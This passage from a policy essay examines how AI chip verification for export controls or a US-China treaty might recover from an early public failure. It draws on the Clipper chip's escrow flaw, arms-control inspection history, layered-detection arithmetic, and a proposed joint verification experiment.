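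The facts to check would also be different. Huawei's chips do not report to Nvidia, so a system for American exports would miss a growing part of China's computing power. And if a treaty limited the training of new AI models, a chip's location would not show whether it was training one. According to the Oxford report, states could verify many agreements without speculative new technology, even under pessimistic assumptions. Existing hardware would be enough for some agreements, but others would need major investment in equipment that is not yet in place.

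Export enforcement could still help verify a treaty. One clause of the Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department keep a record of the location and user of every advanced chip that leaves the United States. Rehman wants this to be compulsory because the record could later give treaty inspectors a starting point, as lists of nuclear material do for the IAEA. But the record would be least reliable for smuggled chips, and it would leave out every chip China made for itself.

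## Would an early failure discredit AI chip verification or improve it?

The argument that an early failure would do lasting harm rests on four claims. Chip verification has organised opponents, who would exploit a public failure. Flaws are hard to fix in chips that customers already own. China already suspects American chips of containing backdoors, so a real flaw would look like proof. And by the time engineers had built something better, the chance to use it might have passed. Anyone who accepts all four claims should want to delay chip verification until it works well. The nearest precedent, an encryption chip that the US government promoted in the 1990s, seems at first to support them.

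### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that encrypted telephone calls. The government worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, so it persuaded AT&T to switch to Clipper, a new chip designed by the National Security Agency (NSA). The public heard about Clipper in April 1993. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) is a retrospective by the researcher who found the chip's best-known flaw.

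Each Clipper chip had its own secret key, and a copy was to be split between two agencies. At the start of a call, the chip sent a 128-bit field containing its serial number, an encrypted copy of the key for that call and a 16-bit checksum. Police with a wiretap could get the chip's key from the agencies and use it to decrypt the call. To stop users from leaving the field out, the receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it received a field with a valid checksum.

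The NSA had given Matt Blaze, who worked at AT&T's research laboratories, a card with a related chip to experiment with. In 1994 he found that the receiving chip relied entirely on the checksum, because it did not have the sender's secret key. A 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so a user could try made-up fields until the chip accepted one. The user could then use the government's strong encryption without giving the police a field that would let them decrypt the messages.

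The New York Times put the discovery on its front page. The government's standards institute, NIST, replied on 2 June 1994 in its *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*. NIST quoted Blaze's estimate that the trick took 28 minutes, far too long for setting up a phone call, and said that anyone who wanted to avoid wiretaps would choose something simpler, such as a different encryption device. The objection about delay was fair for telephones, but the card Blaze had tested was meant for email, where a delay matters less. The availability of simpler methods was also a good argument against Clipper itself, since the criminals it was aimed at could use them too.

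Engineers could have corrected the flaw in a new design. At the same speed, a 32-bit checksum would have lengthened the search from 28 minutes to about three and a half years. The government tried for several years to revive the idea under other names, but by the end of the decade it had given up and relaxed its export rules on encryption. AT&T was the only company that made a full product with the system.

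Blaze thinks Clipper would probably have failed even without his paper, though the paper may have hastened its end. A central store of everyone's keys would have been a tempting target for spies. Software could encrypt messages at almost no cost, while Clipper needed a special chip. Critics had raised objections like these before Blaze found the flaw, and he has little reason to play down his own discovery. The flaw therefore explains little of Clipper's failure.

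Clipper's bad reputation long outlasted the programme. In 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China demanded documents about an alleged backdoor in Nvidia's H20 chip, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*. The company's chief security officer responded that August in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which cites Clipper as a warning against controls built into chips. The post refers to flaws that could let "malicious parties" tamper with the software. Blaze's finding does not fit that description, because his trick did not let anyone read or alter another person's messages. Three decades later, people remember that Clipper was a disaster but not why, much as the discredit hypothesis predicts.

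Yet Nvidia introduced its own location software four months after that warning. This was consistent with the post, in which Nvidia had approved of optional software that the user controls. The company still offered tracking, but Clipper's reputation seems to have affected which kind it was willing to offer.

Location checks also avoid two of Clipper's main problems. The server that pings a chip needs only the chip's public key, so the system does not require a central store of secrets that would unlock customers' data. And a buyer who dislikes the feature cannot replace an advanced AI chip with free software. But as with Clipper, the buyer pays for a feature that mainly helps the government.

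### How strong is the case for harm?

The opponents are organised. Faisal reports that in 2025 Nvidia lobbied, with White House support, to remove a related chip measure from the defence bill. Senator Jim Banks said the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists against his bill, and complained that Nvidia now claimed to support the bill. This apparent change of position suggests that the opposition depends on the alternative, and that a company facing a ban on sales may prefer a location check.

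The effect of an early failure would also depend on whether Congress had already made chip checks compulsory. If it had, opponents would have to pass a new law to get rid of them, whereas opponents of the test ban needed only 34 senators to stop it in 1999. Opponents of chip checks could still press the Commerce Department to accept the weakest check the law allows. Newsroom America lists site inspections, company statements and pings as the options in the bill, and a statement would be the easiest for a company to provide.

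Whether engineers can repair a chip after sale depends on where the flaw is. Nvidia could correct many mistakes by updating the firmware (a chip's built-in software). AI Frontiers expects Nvidia to add location checks to existing chips the same way. A smuggler would refuse to install the update, but a server could then treat the outdated chip as suspicious.

A stolen key is much harder to deal with, because no update can make it secret again. The server can reject keys known to be stolen, but some thefts may go undetected. Researchers have started to work on this problem before any public failure, as in Tee and Happel's work on hardware fingerprints. Lawmakers are less prepared, and CSIS noted that the draft Chip Security Act did not specify how to verify a chip's location once its trusted hardware was compromised.

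China's suspicions predate any known flaw, so a failure might not change many minds in Beijing. It could matter more in countries that buy the chips. In November 2026 the Commerce Department began requiring licences to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, which it considers likely routes for smuggling. A flaw that exposed customers there to spying would give them good reason to look for other suppliers. Huawei's chips were still far behind in quality and quantity in 2025, according to Transformer, but China reportedly planned to triple its AI chip production in 2026.

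That growth in production is also the best reason to think there may not be enough time to repair a failed system. The more chips China makes, the less anyone will learn from tracking American ones. Political interest has been easier to regain. In 2025 the historian Chris Miller told Transformer that the White House was giving more weight to American companies' market share. A little over a year later, congressional leaders had agreed to put three chip-export measures into the defence bill. If a repair takes months, a government could probably still be persuaded to use the system. If it takes ten years, as replacing the 1958 Geneva network did, the chips that matter might be Chinese by the time it is finished.

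### Is it better to start with a weak system?

Baker draws nearly the opposite lesson from arms control. Nuclear inspectors began with research reactors and later covered every declared nuclear site. The first American and Soviet missile agreements relied on satellites, and later ones added inspectors, at first only for medium-range missiles and then for the more important long-range ones. Each step let governments find out that inspections were tolerable. Baker therefore recommends building a limited system for AI before there is enough political will for a strong one, and giving it powers that officials can extend without starting again.

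He also thinks the burden on states would be bearable. By his rough calculations, inspecting AI data centres would cost about as much as states already accept for nuclear inspections, or less. Nearly all states have told inspectors where their nuclear facilities are, so disclosing data centre locations would have a precedent. But his conclusion depends on researchers first developing secure ways to inspect chips without exposing the owner's data.

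The historical pattern is weaker evidence than it looks because, although every strong system had a weaker predecessor, many weak systems never became strong. The ban on biological weapons has had no inspectors for half a century, and New START dropped the permanent monitoring posts that earlier missile treaties had used. The nuclear inspection agreement of 1971 did improve, but only after Iraq had exploited its main gap for years. Baker himself blames the delay on fragile assumptions and an agreement that was too hard to change.

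His point about flexible powers has better support. In the 1990s, changes that the IAEA's members could approve by majority vote, such as using new technology at inspections, came years earlier than changes that each country had to ratify. The Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department some of this flexibility by letting it strengthen the required checks through regulation, though a later administration could use the same discretion to weaken them. Commerce also needs resources to act, and Transformer describes the bureau that enforces export controls as extremely short of them.

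### Would several layers soften the blow?

A system with several independent checks should survive the failure of one. Baker and colleagues designed their six layers so that each could in principle verify an agreement alone. A security feature in a chip might log what the chip has done. A device on the network cables could copy the data passing between chips, and power meters could show whether the declared work accounts for all the electricity used. The other three layers rely on people and could reveal data centres without this equipment.

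If each of the six layers has only a 30 per cent chance of detecting a particular violation, and they work independently, the chance that at least one detects it is 1 − 0.7^6, or 88 per cent. If a published flaw makes one layer useless, that chance falls only to 83 per cent. If all three technical layers share the flaw, the three that rely on people still have a 66 per cent chance of detecting the violation.

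The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. If each layer produces a false alarm in 2 per cent of checks, and any one alarm counts as an accusation, an honest country would be wrongly accused in 11 per cent of checks. Governments would therefore need to agree how many layers must raise an alarm before they act. The layers also may not be independent. A government that intimidates whistleblowers can also coach the people inspectors interview, and one chip supplier could compromise several devices.

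The technical layers are not ready, and Baker and colleagues call for pilot programmes and for skilled attackers to try to defeat the equipment. They consider the layers that rely on people much closer to use, though nobody knows how well those would work against a state that picks its staff for loyalty. The current American proposals to catch smugglers would let a company use only one kind of check. An early failure of pings might persuade Congress to require a second.

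### How quickly do new chips replace old ones?

AI companies keep buying newer chips, so a flaw in one generation need not last as long as a flaw in a missile factory. A correction spreads faster when chips are retired sooner and sales grow more quickly. If chips last five years and sales are steady, those sold in the past two years make up 40 per cent of chips in use. If sales double every year, they make up 77 per cent.

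This is of limited help against smuggling, because once buyers know that an older generation is easy to hide, smugglers will want those chips more. The signed reports that Nvidia's location tool relies on cover only its newest chips. Still, old chips lose value as better ones appear, so a flaw that nobody can fix matters less each year. Arms inspectors had no such advantage. The IAEA used much the same metal seal for over 50 years.

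### Five forecasts

In earlier cases, monitoring methods usually recovered if the fault was fixable and someone had a lasting reason to pay for the repair, while agreements depended on whether governments wanted them at the time. The forecasts below apply that pattern to five ways AI chip verification could fail in public. Their percentages are judgements of how confident a reader might reasonably be, and they assume that Congress has already made some check compulsory. "Recovery" means that within three years of the failure, the US government relies on a technical location check that works better than the one that failed. If the failure was a missed deadline, any working technical location check counts.

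| Failure | Closest earlier case | Chance of recovery | Likely effect on a US-China agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest chips flagged as smuggled | Overestimated Soviet tests | 75 per cent | Small, unless officials accuse China on the strength of the alarms |
| Smuggled chips reported as in place | Iraq's secret programme | 80 per cent | Stronger demands for inspections |
| Security hole that only helps smugglers | The missile tag that Livermore defeated | 65 per cent | Distrust of chip-based checks, more interest in outside devices |
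| Security hole that exposes honest customers | Clipper, in part | 35 per cent | Serious harm to any check built into American chips |
| Missed deadline | CargoScan's late start | 60 per cent | Small |

False alarms about Soviet tests went on for years partly because they did the American government little harm. Wrongly flagged chips would hurt customers, and both the customers and Nvidia could complain to Congress. An owner could also clear a chip by letting someone inspect it, whereas the Soviet Union had no simple way to prove the size of an explosion. The main risk is that officials would stop the complaints by ignoring most alarms, which would leave the check in place but make it nearly useless.

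Finding a warehouse full of missing chips in China would probably lead to reform, because everyone would understand what had gone wrong and the US government would still want to stop smuggling. Inspectors might get more money and give owners less notice of visits. Congress could instead decide that tracking had failed and ban sales to whole regions, which is the main reason the forecast for reform is not higher.

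The effect of a security flaw would depend mostly on whom it harms. If it only helps smugglers, Nvidia and the government would both have reason to fix it, and other researchers would try to break the new version. Sandia improved its missile tag this way, although no treaty ever used it. A flaw that let outsiders spy on customers would turn those customers against the verification feature itself. Nvidia would probably switch the feature off while it looked for a fix, and might have trouble persuading anyone to accept it again. Physical inspections could then replace it, just as wiretapping continued without the Clipper chip. Blaze reports that police encountered encryption in only six of 3,194 wiretaps in the latest annual count he had, and that it never stopped them from getting the evidence.

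After a missed deadline, Commerce would most likely accept periodic audits and grant more time for anything harder. Opponents would say they had warned that the mandate was infeasible, just as opponents of the INF Treaty pointed to the delays to CargoScan. Nvidia would have trouble making that argument, because its own tool is already in use.

All of these chances would be higher if a friendly researcher found the fault before smugglers did, and lower if the failure came before Congress had passed a law, when a few undecided legislators could still block it.

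### Where the comparison is weak

Governments ran the instruments in almost all the earlier cases, but Nvidia makes the chips, sells them and runs the most advanced tracking service. It also has a strong interest in finding that its customers are honest. On 30 November 2026 it created the post of chief compliance officer, who reports to both the chief executive and the board, and BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia puts new compliance chief under CEO Huang, raising governance concerns* (2026) describes worries about that arrangement. The US government also had a stake in its estimates of Soviet tests, but academic seismologists could use their own records to show that it was wrong. Nobody outside Nvidia has comparable data on where its chips are.

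AI chip verification also has no standing inspectorate. When the world learned about Iraq's nuclear weapons programme in 1991, the IAEA already had trained staff, a laboratory and legal powers it had not fully used. CSET has proposed an independent body to run the location servers, but until one exists, responsibility will be split between Nvidia and the US Commerce Department, and the lessons of a failure could easily be lost.

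Because there is no treaty, the United States can change its export rules without asking China, which should make repairs faster than at the IAEA. But it also means the two countries have no private forum for discussing a strange reading. When the Soviet Union blocked CargoScan, experts could go to the factory and settle the matter, whereas a dispute about chips might begin in public.

Technology also changes much faster than geology. The rock under Nevada and Kazakhstan stayed the same, so what seismologists learned there in the 1960s was still useful twenty years later. A successful test on today's chips may be weak evidence that verification will work on the next generation.

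Baker adds that governments negotiated nuclear inspections after the destructive power of nuclear weapons was clear, whereas some dangers of AI were still speculative when he wrote in 2023, so he expected states to accept less cost and intrusion for AI verification. He also lists environmental sampling as a difference. Inspectors can find uranium particles years after a secret plant has closed, but a finished training run leaves no similar physical residue.

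### A joint experiment for AI chips

The 1988 experiment gave both governments evidence from equipment they trusted. An American and Chinese equivalent could use one data centre in each country. The host would run jobs on its chips, some allowed by a mock agreement and some banned by it, and the visitors would try to tell which were which. A trial on a few dozen chips would not be enough, because Baker and colleagues are concerned with work that occupies thousands of chips for months.

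The two sides would first have to agree on test conditions. They could avoid exposing company secrets by using publicly available AI models. China would probably want to include Huawei's chips, and American export rules would limit which Nvidia chips could be in the Chinese hall. The H200 might be a practical choice because, according to Faisal, Washington still allows it into China case by case. A joint team could record every job as it ran and keep the list from the people reading the instruments until they had given their answers. Those answers could then be checked against the list, whereas the negotiators of 1988 had to treat one method's estimate as the true yield.

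Each country would bring its own timing servers, network devices and power meters. It could supply several copies of each and let the other side take some apart, as in the schemes for checking warheads. If both sets of instruments watched the same jobs, analysts could see whether disagreements came from the equipment or from the people interpreting the data.

The governments should also state the expected errors before they start. In 1988 the American readings of an American test came out above the treaty limit, and the Soviet news agency reported this in a headline. With chip verification, the two sides could repeat the test often enough to measure the error rates. To show with 95 per cent confidence that false alarms occur in less than 2 per cent of cases, they would need to run 149 compliant jobs in a row without a false alarm. To show with the same confidence that the system catches more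 than 90 per cent of violations, they would need it to catch 29 in a row. If the system made any mistakes, they would need more runs.

Both sides would then publish the results, including the mistakes, so that outside scientists could check them. After 1988 the US government refused to release yields that could have helped seismologists improve their estimates. Some secrecy about chips is easier to justify, because a full account of how someone fooled a sensor would help smugglers. The two governments could publish the error rates at once and hold back the details of a flaw until engineers had fixed it.

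The test would show little if no host tried to cheat, so each side would also have to let a team try to deceive the other's instruments. That is probably the hardest condition to meet, because a government that had found a very good way to cheat would be tempted to keep it secret for later use.
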